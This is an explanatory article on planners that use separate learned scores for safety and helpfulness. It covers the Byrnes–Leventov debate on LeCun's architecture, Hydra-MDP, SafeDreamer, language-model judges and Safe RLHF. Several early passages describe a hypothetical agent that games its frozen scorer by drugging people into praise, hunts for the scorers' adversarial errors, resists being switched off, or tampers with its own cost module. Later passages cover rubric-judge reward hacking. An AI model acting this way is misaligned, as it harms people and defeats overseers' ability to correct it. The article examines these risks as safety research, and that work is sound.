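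He then imagines the agent strapping people into beds and keeping them on heroin drips until they are so delirious that they repeatedly thank it for continuing. The agent is interacting with people who show joy, praise it and feel no pain, so the network may well give the scene a near-perfect score. Byrnes sees no strong reason to believe the agent wouldn't do something like this, though he doesn't claim it certainly would.

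Splitting the network into five separate scorers would not help in this case. All five would rate the plan acceptable, so it would pass even if each scorer could block it alone. A sixth scorer for consent could stop the plan, but only if the designers had thought of consent beforehand and could train a model to recognise it.

One commenter objected that the example only shows a bad choice of objective, and that a better one would predict how people today would judge the outcome if they were well informed and free from manipulation. Byrnes agrees that the proposal is easy to improve, but maintains that nobody has a proposal that gives strong reason to believe the resulting AI would not want to kill people. He says his own proposals don't meet this demanding standard either.

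### Failures that the planner looks for

The frozen network has to score scenes that may be very different from the ones people rated, and the critic has to estimate the future intrinsic cost of plans that may be very different from anything the agent has experienced. Either can generalise badly, and fixing one does not fix the other. A critic that predicted the network's scores perfectly could still approve the heroin plan, and a perfect network would offer little protection if the critic wrongly predicted that a harmful plan would score well.

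Byrnes calls both problems adversarial because the agent itself searches for the errors. Suppose it notices that films of happy people trigger the network, so it starts making its own. While adjusting the image settings, it discovers textures that produce extremely high scores. The result need not look like happiness to anyone else. If people then want to switch the film off, the agent has a reason to resist.

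Byrnes's example for the critic is an agent that can invent new technology, and so can consider plans unlike anything in history. If the critic mistakenly gives one of these plans a very low cost, a planner that searches for low costs is likely to find it. Byrnes adds that the agent will see the plan as a brilliant solution. LeCun's use of gradients could make the search more effective, since researchers often construct images that fool a classifier by following the gradient of its output.

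A penalty for unfamiliar plans might reduce the danger. Byrnes sees some promise in the idea but expects the obvious versions to stop the agent from learning new things or doing research.

Another commenter pointed out that the intrinsic cost would receive the internal representations of the perception module and world model instead of raw video. The position paper supports this reading. Byrnes answers that this might make unfamiliar scenes easier to judge, but would make the examples harder for people to label. A representation may include how the agent is thinking about a scene, such as whether it is attending to someone's physical pleasure or to that person's distress. The world model also continues to learn, so its representations may change while the network that scores them stays frozen, which could make the safety score unreliable.

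In the same discussion, Leventov suggested slowing the world model's learning enough for scorers and people to keep up. He thought its higher levels might have to stay largely unchanged for five years at a time. That would ease the mismatch, but an agent that can barely revise its main concepts for five years would be poorly suited to the scientific work Byrnes has in mind.

### A monitor and many critics

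Leventov thinks that some tension between an agent's own drives and its social ones may be useful, because a completely obedient robot could be dangerous in the wrong hands. In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (Leventov, 2023), he proposes to monitor that tension with a module he calls the Altruism Controller. (H-JEPA is LeCun's design for a world model that makes predictions at several levels of detail.)

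The Altruism Controller learns how much social costs and instrumental costs, such as power and resources, usually contribute to a plan in a given context. When a robot opens a kitchen cabinet to look for a knife, instrumental costs normally dominate. When it plans a whole day, the happiness of the people around it should matter more than a full battery. If instrumental costs influence the plan for the day unusually strongly, or the situation is completely new, the module makes the agent reconsider at a higher level or reconfigure its actor to produce more social plans.

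This is a reasonable response to the conflict between drives, because it could catch a plan that the robot prefers mainly for the sake of its battery. But the heroin plan would look exceptionally altruistic, since its low cost comes from joy and praise. The monitor only compares the cost terms with each other, so it has no independent way to detect an error in one of them.

Leventov's more ambitious answer to that problem is to add many separate components to the critic, each trained to judge whether the agent's plans follow one discipline as humans practise it. The disciplines include ethics, epistemology (the study of knowledge), mathematics, physics, game theory and psychology. He argues that the critic needs them because a goal such as making people happy depends on theories of what happiness is, how anyone can know that people are happy, and which ways of making them happy are acceptable.

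If these critics worked, they would cover much of what the five ratings miss. An ethics critic could penalise the plan because the people in the beds never consented. A psychology critic could discount praise from a delirious person as evidence of wellbeing, and an epistemology critic could discount the edited film as evidence that anyone is happy. The critics would score the reasons behind a plan as well as the predicted scene, so a bad plan would pass only if several quite different critics all scored it wrongly.

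Leventov doubts that a network can learn an abstract discipline by imitating examples, and he notes that people disagree about the disciplines themselves. He expects the work to require research on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He also acknowledges that the Altruism Controller could fail or that the robot could tamper with it. He agrees with Byrnes about tampering, since a robot that can alter itself could also alter the "immutable" intrinsic cost.

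Byrnes set aside disagreement among people by supposing that only Alice's opinion counts and that she is sure she knows whether a plan follows good philosophy or physics. He said he still had no idea, even vaguely, what code to write. Alice could label examples, but her labels would train another network that has to judge unfamiliar plans while the agent searches for the network's mistakes. Leventov proposes better criteria than the five ratings, but does not explain why the scorers for them would generalise any better.

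### The exemplary actor

Leventov answered later in May 2023 with a concrete procedure. He starts with a language-model agent he calls the exemplary actor, built on a model more powerful than any available at the time. The agent writes a plan, then criticises and revises it using a textbook on rationality, then one on epistemology, then one on physics and so on, possibly through dozens of books. It stops when further criticism no longer changes the plan.

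The exemplary actor then generates training data for LeCun's kind of agent by producing plans and explanations for a practically unlimited number of imagined situations. Leventov uses a GFlowNet, a method that trains a network to generate options with probability proportional to how good they are. LeCun's agent learns to form a plan in its internal representations, explain the plan in words, and recover the plan from those words. It also learns to predict what its sensors will detect, which should connect its plans to the physical world.

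Nobody has to write a cost function. In Leventov's setup, the reward $R$ of a written plan $x$ and its cost $E$ are related by

$$R(x) \propto e^{-E(x)},$$

so the kind of plan that the exemplary actor tends to write has a low cost by implication. He concludes that the cost module becomes unnecessary, and the separate critics disappear with it. He also calls his earlier Altruism Controller unprincipled, because careful ethical reasoning doesn't divide neatly into social and instrumental costs. Adding the two can go wrong in extreme cases. If the agent's own destruction has infinite cost, for example, it will never sacrifice itself, however many people that would save.

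This gives Byrnes a procedure, but it moves the safety problem to the exemplary actor. Leventov admits that the language model may have alien ways of thinking that influence a plan without appearing in its explanation. He also says repeated criticism probably won't make plans follow the textbooks strictly. The second agent would copy any remaining errors. It might also learn to give good explanations for selfish plans, and Leventov hopes to discourage this by using the exemplary actor's early drafts as negative examples.

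A commenter asked why anyone who already had an aligned language-model agent would use it to train another agent that is harder to understand. Leventov conceded there was "not much reason", although he had expected significant advantages when he began writing. The second agent might be faster, but he doubted that deciding in a second instead of ten minutes would matter much. Training it could cost far more than training the language model, and it would become outdated as science advanced, while the language-model agent would only need new textbooks. He thought the second agent might be worthwhile if language models proved safe but lacked an essential connection to the physical world, a combination he considered unlikely.

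### What remains of the claim to safety by design

The exchange gives good reason not to conclude that an agent is safe because its guardrails are fixed. A fixed term can measure the wrong thing, and LeCun's published outline does not explain how to choose one that measures the right thing. Byrnes's stronger prediction, that the drives LeCun describes would almost certainly produce an AI that wants to kill people, is less well supported because it relies on his reconstruction of a few sentences and assumes an agent far more capable than any that could be tested in 2023.

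Separate critics could still be an improvement, but neither Leventov nor Byrnes tested them. Leventov dropped them because he found a way to do without a cost function. Byrnes's question about code now has a partial answer, because a developer can prompt a language model to judge planning or logical consistency, as Jia and colleagues did. But Jia and colleagues had no planner searching for plans that would fool the judges.

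Byrnes mentions that if researchers could read what a trained critic has learned, they could compare its preferences directly with what the designers intended, without needing a perfect intrinsic cost. Separate critics might make this easier if each contained fewer concepts, although a critic for ethics would not be simple.

LeCun's idea of checking predicted consequences for danger before an agent acts doesn't depend on his architecture, and researchers have begun to test it on language-model agents. *SafePred* (2026) describes such a check for agents that operate computers, and argues that predicting future states helps it recognise long-term risks that checking only the current action would miss. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) finds that the benefit varies between models and environments. Giving the predictions more influence did not steadily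 improve safety, and using them to constrain the agent sometimes stopped it from completing its task. These findings are only indirect evidence about LeCun's design, but they are relevant because his guardrails also depend on prediction.

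## How do working planners use separate learned scores today?

The dispute over LeCun's architecture concerned agents far more capable than any that people could test. Simpler planners that use several learned scores to choose between plans already exist, mostly for simulated cars and robots, and some of their developers have published what happened when they removed a score.

To test whether scores should be separate, researchers have to compare the planner with one that receives the same information in a single combined score. Removing a safety score only tests whether the planner needs information about safety, which is rarely in doubt. Few papers report the comparison with a combined score, and the clearest example comes from driving.

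### Driving planners

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hydra-MDP*, describe the planner that won a challenge on NAVSIM, a driving benchmark built from recorded traffic. NAVSIM takes a planned path and simulates the next few seconds, during which other road users don't react to the car. It then grades the path:

$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times DDC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}$$

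The three factors in front measure whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault ($NC$), stays on drivable ground ($DAC$) and follows the direction of its lane ($DDC$). The fraction averages time to collision ($TTC$), comfort ($C$) and progress ($EP$). A path that gets 0.6 for progress and 1 for everything else scores 10/12, or 0.83. If the same path leaves the drivable area, $DAC$ and the whole score are zero. Hydra-MDP leaves out $DDC$ because of an implementation problem.

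A car on the road can't calculate this score because the rules use the true positions of lanes and vehicles, and the car has only its sensors. Li and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict the parts of the score from camera and lidar data. They randomly sampled 700,000 paths from a database of recorded driving and grouped them into 8,192 typical paths, each four seconds long. They then ran the rule-based evaluator on all 8,192 paths in every training scene. For each criterion, a separate head of the network learned to predict the evaluator's score. Another head learned to predict how close each path was to the one the human driver took.

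The planner scores only this list of paths in every situation, so the heads never have to score an unfamiliar path, even in a new scene. This removes much of the danger Byrnes saw in a planner that searches for its scorers' mistakes.

To choose a path, the planner looks for the lowest value of

$$-\big(w_1\log S_{im} + w_2\log S_{NC} + w_3\log S_{DAC} + w_4\log(5S_{TTC} + 2S_{C} + 5S_{EP})\big),$$

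where each $S$ is a head's prediction and $S_{im}$ is the similarity to human driving. Li and colleagues chose the weights by trying many combinations. The best values were usually between 0.01 and 0.1 for imitation, between 0.1 and 1 for collisions and drivable area, and between 1 and 10 for the remaining group.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the predictions, so the rule resembles NAVSIM's formula, but the weights change how strict it is. In NAVSIM, a collision sets the whole score to zero. With a collision weight of 0.1, lowering a path's predicted chance of avoiding a collision from certainty to one in a thousand only halves its combined score, since $0.001^{0.1}$ is about 0.5. Good scores on other criteria can therefore outweigh a likely collision. The planner uses weights because some heads predict their criterion better than others, and rejecting every path that an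 unreliable head scores poorly would eliminate good paths.

All the results below use the same network to process the sensor data. The drivable-area and progress columns show two of the sub-scores, as percentages.

| Version | Drivable area | Progress | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human drivers only | 89.1 | 76.0 | 80.9 |
| One head for the overall score | 88.9 | 74.8 | 80.2 |
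| Separate heads | 91.7 | 77.6 | 83.0 |
| Separate heads, tuned weights | 96.1 | 77.8 | 85.7 |
| Separate heads, tuned weights, progress head added | 96.0 | 78.7 | 86.5 |

The planner did slightly worse with the single head than with imitation alone, even though the head was trained on the same overall score that NAVSIM uses for grading. Li and colleagues attribute this to the score's irregular distribution. A likely explanation is that multiplying the component scores loses information. A path into a wall and a path that just clips the verge both score zero, so a head trained only on the overall score can't learn what was wrong with either, whereas separate heads get a label for each fault.

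Developers can also tune the weights on separate heads. Doing so added another 2.7 points, mostly by keeping the car on drivable ground. When they then added a head for progress, the car made more progress and its other results barely changed. The comfort head is harder to justify from these figures, because every version scored 100 for comfort, including the one that only imitated people.

The table reports no repeated training runs, so differences of less than a point may be due to chance. The 2.8-point gap between separate heads and a single head is more convincing, but a bigger image network and sharper images had a larger effect, raising the score from 86.5 to 90.3. The winning entry reached 91.0 by combining the sub-scores of three such planners.

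Hand-written checks improved scores much less than learned heads did. When the developers took an imitation planner with 4,096 paths and screened its choices with rules applied to the objects its own network had detected, its score rose from 79.7 to 79.9. Learned heads with the same number of paths reached 82.6. The rules were sound but relied on faulty detections, whereas the heads learned to predict the rules' verdicts directly from the sensor data.

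In *Hydra-MDP++*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) matched the winning score with a successor planner, which reached 91.0 using a single model and camera images alone. They also noticed that the planner ran red lights, drifted from the centre of its lane and swerved when its chosen path changed from one moment to the next. NAVSIM's original score did not fully cover these faults, so a planner could score well and still drive badly.

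Li and colleagues responded by adding more scoring heads. The new traffic-light score, for instance, is zero if the car crosses a crosswalk on red within four seconds. They say their framework can take in more criteria as developers write new rules, which is one of the advantages people hope to get from separate scores. But someone still had to watch the car drive to notice which criteria were missing.

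Li and colleagues left one of the new criteria, which measures swerving, out of the precomputed labels. To measure swerving, the evaluator has to compare the path the planner chooses now with the one it chose a moment earlier, so it can't grade the list of paths in advance. Any criterion that depends on the planner's own earlier choices has the same problem.

Other groups have kept building planners that score candidate paths. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on training driving policies, cites several, including DriveSuprim and SparseDriveV2, whose subtitle begins "Scoring is all you need".

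### Planning inside a world model

While the car is driving, Hydra-MDP's heads predict the evaluator's scores for each path directly, without a world model to simulate the path. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) is closer to LeCun's proposal, which it cites. Its agent learns a world model that predicts a reward and a cost for every simulated state. The reward measures progress on the task, such as moving toward a target, and the cost measures harm, such as touching an obstacle. Two critics estimate how much reward and how much cost will follow after the simulation stops. All four predictors learn from the rewards and costs that the simulated environment returns after each action.

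Where LeCun adds guardrail costs to the task cost, SafeDreamer sets a limit. It looks for behaviour $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi J^R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^C(\pi) \le b,$$

where $J^R$ is the total expected reward, $J^C$ the total expected cost and $b$ the highest acceptable cost. In the version that plans at decision time, each decision goes as follows:

1. The agent samples 500 sequences of 15 actions and simulates them in its world model.
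2. For each sequence, it takes the average predicted cost per step and scales it up to a whole episode.
3. If enough sequences stay below the limit, the agent discards the rest and ranks the safe ones by predicted reward. If too few do, it ignores reward and ranks all sequences by how little they cost.
4. It generates new sequences that resemble the best ones and repeats the process, six rounds in all.
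5. It carries out the first action of a resulting sequence and plans again.

When enough safe sequences are available, the planner rejects any sequence whose predicted harm is above the limit, however high its reward. A second version also subtracts a multiple of the predicted harm when it ranks the safe sequences, and increases that multiple when the agent has been causing too much harm in practice.

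Huang and colleagues set the limit at 2 for tasks with camera input, although zero would be the natural choice. Their cost predictors return small positive values even when the agent is completely safe, so a limit of zero might rule out every sequence. The limit therefore has to allow for the predictors' errors as well as actual harm.

A third version uses the same predictions to train a policy, which then acts without planning. Most of the published figures come from this version. In a car-racing game that gives one penalty point for each step with a skidding wheel, it averaged 0.04 penalty points, against 580.1 for DreamerV3, the world-model agent that SafeDreamer builds on. Its reward was only slightly lower, at 763.1 against 775.1. On a harder racetrack with barriers, its penalty was 0.43 against DreamerV3's 56.36, but its reward was about a fifth lower, at 25.3 against 32.2.

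These reductions are large mainly because DreamerV3 has no cost model, so nothing in its training discouraged its skidding. The comparison shows that an agent can learn to avoid a harm when the simulator reports every instance of it, sometimes with little loss in task performance. It doesn't establish that the cost has to be separate from the reward.

In a test in the MetaDrive simulator, SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten trial drives, with an average cost of 2.2. A standard learner with reward shaping, which usually means building the penalties into the reward, arrived 72 per cent of the time, with a cost of 14.1. Separate costs may explain only part of the difference, because that learner also had no world model and the trial drives took place on the training road.

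Having a separate cost is not enough either. LAMBDA, an earlier world-model agent, also keeps reward and cost apart, but SafeDreamer earned similar rewards on a set of robot tasks at 94.3 per cent lower cost than LAMBDA. A cost predictor can't respond to an obstacle that the world model has failed to represent. Huang and colleagues found that the size of the world model's internal state and how well it learned to reconstruct observations greatly affected how far they could reduce costs.

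SafeDreamer's results also suggest that the cost critic helps the planner stay safe. One rival planner predicted perfectly because it used the real simulator instead of a learned world model, but it struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles. It had no critic to estimate what would happen after the last simulated step. The rival planned as far ahead as SafeDreamer but compared only 150 sequences at a time, so the missing critic may not be the only reason it struggled.

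Planning at decision time earned more reward than the trained policy among moving obstacles, perhaps because the agent could predict where they would go. The trained policy did better on a box-pushing task, where it learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box and push faster. The planning versions rarely sampled sequences that used this trick.

*VLM-SAFE* (2025) applies a similar design to driving and learns from recorded data. Its world model, also based on DreamerV3, generates imagined drives with safety estimates that are separate from reward and cost. It uses the imagined drives to train a policy, so its planning happens before the agent acts, as in one version of SafeDreamer.

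### Language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents usually create a judge by prompting a general model with the plan and the criterion to check, without training the model for that criterion. This makes it easy to add criteria, but the model's rating may have little to do with the criterion itself.

The Tower of Hanoi planner of Mondal and colleagues uses judges of this sort. Webb and colleagues published a later version, the brain-inspired Modular Agentic Planner, in *Nature Communications* in 2025. Its monitor decides which moves are valid, and its evaluator alone ranks them by how much progress the predicted result represents, so the two judgements don't need a common scale. The verifiers of Lifshitz and colleagues each check one aspect of an answer and avoid the problem of scales by voting. Their results were mixed, as described earlier.

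Other systems mention several criteria in the prompt but ask for only one number. *GRASP* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) divides planning into three stages. The first writes general guidelines and constraints for a type of task, the second produces a few candidate plans that follow different strategies, and the third scores each candidate from 0 to 100. The evaluator sees one plan at a time, so mistakes in one plan can't affect another's score. It considers both feasibility and the constraints, but the planner receives only the overall score for each plan and picks the plan with the highest.

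Srivastava and colleagues tested what each stage contributes on calendar problems that combine two tasks. The evaluator's contribution depended heavily on the plans it had to judge:

| Stages in use | Without evaluator | With evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Direct planning by the language model | 30.5 | 30.7 |
| Strategies only | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| Guidelines and strategies | 42.5 | 45.7 |

The guidelines without the strategies or the evaluator reached 40.8 per cent. So most of the improvement over direct planning came from writing better plans, and judging them added about three points.

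More candidate plans did not always help. On single calendar tasks, accuracy rose from 73.0 per cent with one candidate to 75.4 with three, then fell to 71.2 with four. Srivastava and colleagues think the more varied plans can mislead the evaluator. If so, four plans are enough to expose its mistakes, whereas Hydra-MDP's heads can be used to choose among thousands of paths because all of those paths were used in their training.

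*PlanGEN* (Parmar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar judge. One prompted model extracts a problem's constraints, such as when each person is free for a meeting. Another checks a plan against them and returns an explanation and a score between −100 and 100. A system with this verification solved 43.1 per cent of meeting-planning problems, compared with 36.8 per cent for one in which the model repeatedly criticised and revised its own work.

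On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same kind of judge was much less reliable. GPT-4o answered 47.98 per cent correctly by itself, but only 40.40 per cent when the system wrote several plans, chose the one with the highest score and followed it. Gemini 2.0 Flash also did worse this way, while the older Gemini 1.5 Pro improved by about ten points. The model did not write a plan when working by itself, so some of the loss may come from planning rather than judging.

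Parmar and colleagues defend their judge with an analysis of about 1,100 answers to science and finance questions, in which answers with higher scores were more likely to be right. But the analysis pools answers to different questions, which is the weakness Landesberg identified, so it gives little evidence of how well the judge chooses between plans for the same question.

*Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) adds a world model. A language model proposes up to eight actions, and the world model predicts a written observation for each. A prompted evaluator then considers progress and risk and gives each action a single score $C$ from 0 to 100, where lower is better. Each action's weight is proportional to $e^{-C/10}$, so an action that scores 10 gets about twenty times the weight of one that scores 40. A final model receives the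 weights and usually takes the top action, but it may choose another or write a new one.

With the model Gemma 4, this agent completed 65.7 per cent of simulated household tasks on the first attempt, against 20.1 per cent for a standard agent that considers one action at a time. Comparing actions accounts for little of that difference, because the agent still completed 60.4 per cent when Lu and colleagues allowed it only one candidate. With eight candidates and much flatter weights, which made the candidates' scores matter less, it completed only 53.7 per cent. On simulated science tasks, flatter weights made almost no difference. The scores therefore seem useful for household tasks but not very useful for the science ones.

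No version of the agent scores only progress or only risk, so the experiment can't show what either adds. Combining them also makes a bad score harder to diagnose. If the server agent gave Plan A a combined score of 30, its developers could not tell whether the score left out the danger to people's files or included it but let the free space outweigh it. They would need to repair the evaluator in the first case and change the trade-off in the second.

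*MARS* (Gao, 2025), which plans for home robots that assist people with disabilities, keeps the criteria separate for longer. An evaluation agent rates each plan from 0 to 10 on four criteria: the user's experience, efficiency, transparency, and ethical and social alignment. If the average is too low, the planner revises the plan, starting with the weakest criterion. In Gao's example, a plan rated 8, 9, 7 and 6 averages 7.5, and ethical and social alignment, rated 6, needs the most attention.

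Separate ratings help with revising a plan because the planner can see what to improve. They offer less protection when the system averages them to decide whether to accept the plan. A plan rated 2 for ethics and 10 on the other three criteria averages 8, so it would pass any threshold that Gao's example passes, even though its ethics rating is far worse.

Another part of the system rates hazards using a formula that Gao wrote by hand, which gives 60 per cent of the weight to severity and 40 per cent to closeness to the user. With the example settings, a completely blocked passage counts as high risk from one metre away but only medium risk from four metres, although a person in a wheelchair can't get through in either case. Unlike a learned scorer, the formula at least makes it easy to see where this result comes from.

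GPT-5 and two human experts ranked the outputs of eleven versions of the system for pictures of indoor scenes, with 1 as the best rank. Removing the fourth component, apparently the evaluation agent, worsened the average rank from 1.73 to 5.43 according to GPT-5, and from 1.53 to 4.03 according to the experts. The judges clearly preferred the plans made with the evaluation agent, but Gao removed the whole agent and did not compare four ratings with one. In a related comparison, the judges ranked outputs on the same four criteria that the agent uses, which favours a system that revises its plans to satisfy them. Because the judges ranked responses to pictures, the result is only weak evidence about whether a robot would keep anyone safe.

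### Why the driving result is hard to repeat

Among these planners, only Hydra-MDP comes with a direct comparison between separate scores and one score for the same total. Separate scores did better, but the setting was narrow, with four-second plans, a fixed list of options and exact rules for every criterion. The heads also learn to predict parts of the benchmark's formula. A better result on NAVSIM therefore shows that they predict those parts well, which can be far from driving well, as the red lights show.

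The supply of labels would be the hardest thing to reproduce elsewhere. In each training scene, the evaluator graded all 8,192 paths, including thousands that no sensible driver would take. SafeDreamer had a similar advantage, because its simulator reported every collision and the agent could crash any number of times. Both planners could therefore learn from a large number of bad plans without hurting anyone.

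Developers of the server agent could try to imitate this by copying the server, running Plans A to D on the copy, and recording how much space each plan frees and which programs stop working. Those records would be good training data for a helpfulness scorer and for part of a safety scorer. But developers would not learn from them that a colleague needs last year's files for an audit, because no one is using the copy to prepare an audit.

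## How is a model trained to score one criterion?

Hydra-MDP's scoring heads learned to imitate exact driving rules, but nobody has such rules for judging whether a server clean-up is safe. Without such rules, developers can get labels from people who compare plans, from outcomes the agent observes, or from a language model that applies written criteria.

### Comparisons

An annotator can say whether Plan A or Plan B is safer without putting a number on either. The formula given earlier for turning such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. A shorter way to write it is

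$$P(\text{B safer than A}) = \sigma(r_B - r_A), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose a safety scorer gives Plan B 1.2 and Plan A 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the scorer predicts a 69 per cent chance that the annotator calls B safer. Training minimises a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the scorer gave to the annotator's actual choice. If she picks B, the loss is 0.37 and training moves the two scores slightly further apart, but if she picks A, the loss is 1.17 and training moves the scores toward each other more than twice as strongly.

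These scores have no natural zero, so a scorer trained only on comparisons cannot learn whether either plan is acceptable. This is a serious limitation for a scorer that is supposed to veto plans.

### Outcomes

An agent can also learn from what happens after it acts. Temporal-difference learning is the standard way to train a value function on delayed outcomes. After each step, it moves the estimate for the previous state toward whatever harm has just occurred plus the estimate for the new state:

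$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\big[c_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big]$$

Here $V$ estimates future harm, $c_{t+1}$ is the harm the agent observes on leaving state $s_t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves.

Say the server agent compresses the logs, deletes the originals and restarts the monitoring page. The page then fails, and the system records one unit of harm. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and all estimates starting at zero, three identical runs give these values:

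| After run | Logs compressed | Originals deleted | Page restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

In the third run, the estimate for "originals deleted" rises from 0.25 to 0.5, halfway to the next state's estimate of 0.75 after run 2. Higher estimates spread to earlier states in this way. If the agent always continues as before, all three estimates approach 1 with enough runs, and the model then predicts trouble as soon as the agent compresses the logs.

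These labels come from observed events, so annotators don't have to guess a plan's consequences. But the system must be able to record the harm, and the agent has to carry out a bad plan, at least in simulation, before the plan can be labeled bad.

### Written criteria

A rubric is a list of written requirements that a judge checks one by one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reward as the kind of weighted sum described earlier. For safety on the server, a developer might give three points for backing up every deleted file, two for keeping all programs running and one for telling the owners. A plan that meets the first and last requirements gets four points out of six.

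Rubrics have become popular for training language models on tasks with no answer key. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), models trained on checklist scores clearly outperformed models trained on a judge's single overall rating. The experiments covered medicine and science, and the paper leaves agent tasks to future work.

How well this works depends on the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with the majority vote of three leading models. On medical answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on 92.1 per cent of requirements, GPT-4o-mini on 82.9 per cent and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 61.9 per cent. In nearly all its errors, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave credit that the majority withheld.

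They also examined about 53,000 cases in which a judge gave credit that all three reference models refused, collected while models trained on the rubric scores. In 36 per cent, the answer met only part of a requirement. In another 35 per cent, the judge credited something the answer had left out or merely implied. Most of the rest involved answers that were on topic but did not make the required point. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar failure, "vacuous credit", in which a judge gives a high score although the required information or action is absent. Such a judge might give a server clean-up plan credit for a backup it never mentions, because careful clean-ups usually include one.

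A judge can score a criterion with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, instead of writing out a verdict. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether an answer meets each requirement. On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the probe agreed with the labels better than the same model's written verdicts did. When the probe supplied the reward for training another model, that model's rubric score on science questions rose from 0.232 to 0.643. Training with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts gave a score of 0.594, and that judge took more than ten times as long. The probe's speed would help a planner that has to score hundreds of candidates.

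### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) is the classic example of using separate models to score helpfulness and harm. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on a reward model's scores. Meta also trained separate helpfulness and safety reward models for Llama 2 in 2023.

Dai and colleagues had annotators first check each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violations and financial crime. Annotators could label an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks for help with a crime, a detailed answer can rank above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. Annotators found it hard to judge the two separately, so the researchers wrote guides with examples. Of about 200 candidate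 annotators, 70 passed the entrance test.

The helpfulness model learned from comparisons alone. The harm model, which Dai and colleagues call a cost model, also learned from the safety labels. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful answer, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big),$$

where $C$ is the predicted cost and $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful answer and $-1$ for a harmless one. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The other two treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero. If a harmless answer has a cost of $-2$, its label term is only 0.13, but at $+2$ it is 2.13, so training pushes the cost below zero. The cost model therefore has the fixed boundary that ordinary comparisons lack.

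In the first round, the cost model correctly identified the more harmful answer in 74.5 per cent of test pairs and correctly classified 95.6 per cent of answers as safe or unsafe. Classification accuracy fell to about 85 per cent in the next two rounds, when the answers came from newer models and the prompts included deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers.

Dai and colleagues used both scorers to train Alpaca-7B, a small language model, to be helpful while keeping its average harmfulness score below a limit. After three rounds of training, annotators marked 2.45 per cent of its answers as harmful, down from 53.08 per cent. They also found the new model's answers more helpful.

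To test the effect of splitting the judgement, the researchers had annotators give one overall preference for the first round's answers instead of judging helpfulness and safety separately. Annotators agreed 61.7 per cent of the time on the overall preference, compared with 69.0 per cent on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety. A model trained on the overall preferences became more helpful but improved much less on harmlessness. That comparison also changed the training method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of having two scorers. The agreement figures are better evidence that separate questions are easier to answer, although annotators still disagreed on about a third of the separate judgements.

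In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that comparisons can push a safe answer's score above zero in the cost model because they outnumber safety labels, with five answers giving ten pairs but only five labels. This argument seems too strong, because the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes both answers' labels in every pair. The labels therefore count more often as the number of pairs grows.

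Their other objection, that the cost model reacts to alarming words, is more convincing. The model scored a harmless reply as clearly unsafe when it advised a novelist to have a character call a locksmith. Pandit and colleagues trained a classifier on safety labels alone and report about 92 per cent agreement with human judgements. Dai and colleagues had found a plain classifier much less effective as a training signal. Both results could be true, because training benefits from a score that shows which of two safe answers is safer, whereas a veto mainly needs to separate safe answers from unsafe ones.

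Later projects kept reward and cost separate. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) moves the trade-off between them to decision time and leaves the language model unchanged.

### One network or several

Newer reward models often put several heads on one shared network, mainly because detailed labels are scarce. People can produce simple preferences in large numbers, but rating every answer for correctness, coherence and verbosity costs much more. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one head on a large set of preferences and another on a smaller set of detailed ratings. They compared this design with two separate networks whose scores they combined.

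The tests of both designs used prompts unlike the training data. When the scores served as a reward for training, the separate networks worked fairly well. When the scores were used to pick the best of up to 405 answers, the separate networks did worse than an ordinary single-score model, because the network trained on scarce ratings was weak and made the total score less accurate. The shared network did better than all the alternatives in both tests. A larger reward model with its own biases stood in for human judgement, so the results show agreement with that model and not directly with people.

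The shared network did about as well when the researchers used only its overall score. Training on the detailed ratings seems to have helped by improving the network's internal representation, so the result supports training on several criteria more than using several scores to decide. Zhang and colleagues' mathematical argument for this effect also assumes that the detailed ratings tend to rise with overall preference. That is plausible for correctness and coherence but much less so for safety, which often conflicts with what a user asked for.

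*Pragma-VL* (2026) supports keeping separate heads. It compared reward models built on the same underlying network, using each to train a model that answers questions about images. The reward model with a single scoring head made the answering model far worse than it was before training. Training safety and helpfulness heads first, then adding a head for the combined score, improved the answering model slightly, and a parallel design did best.

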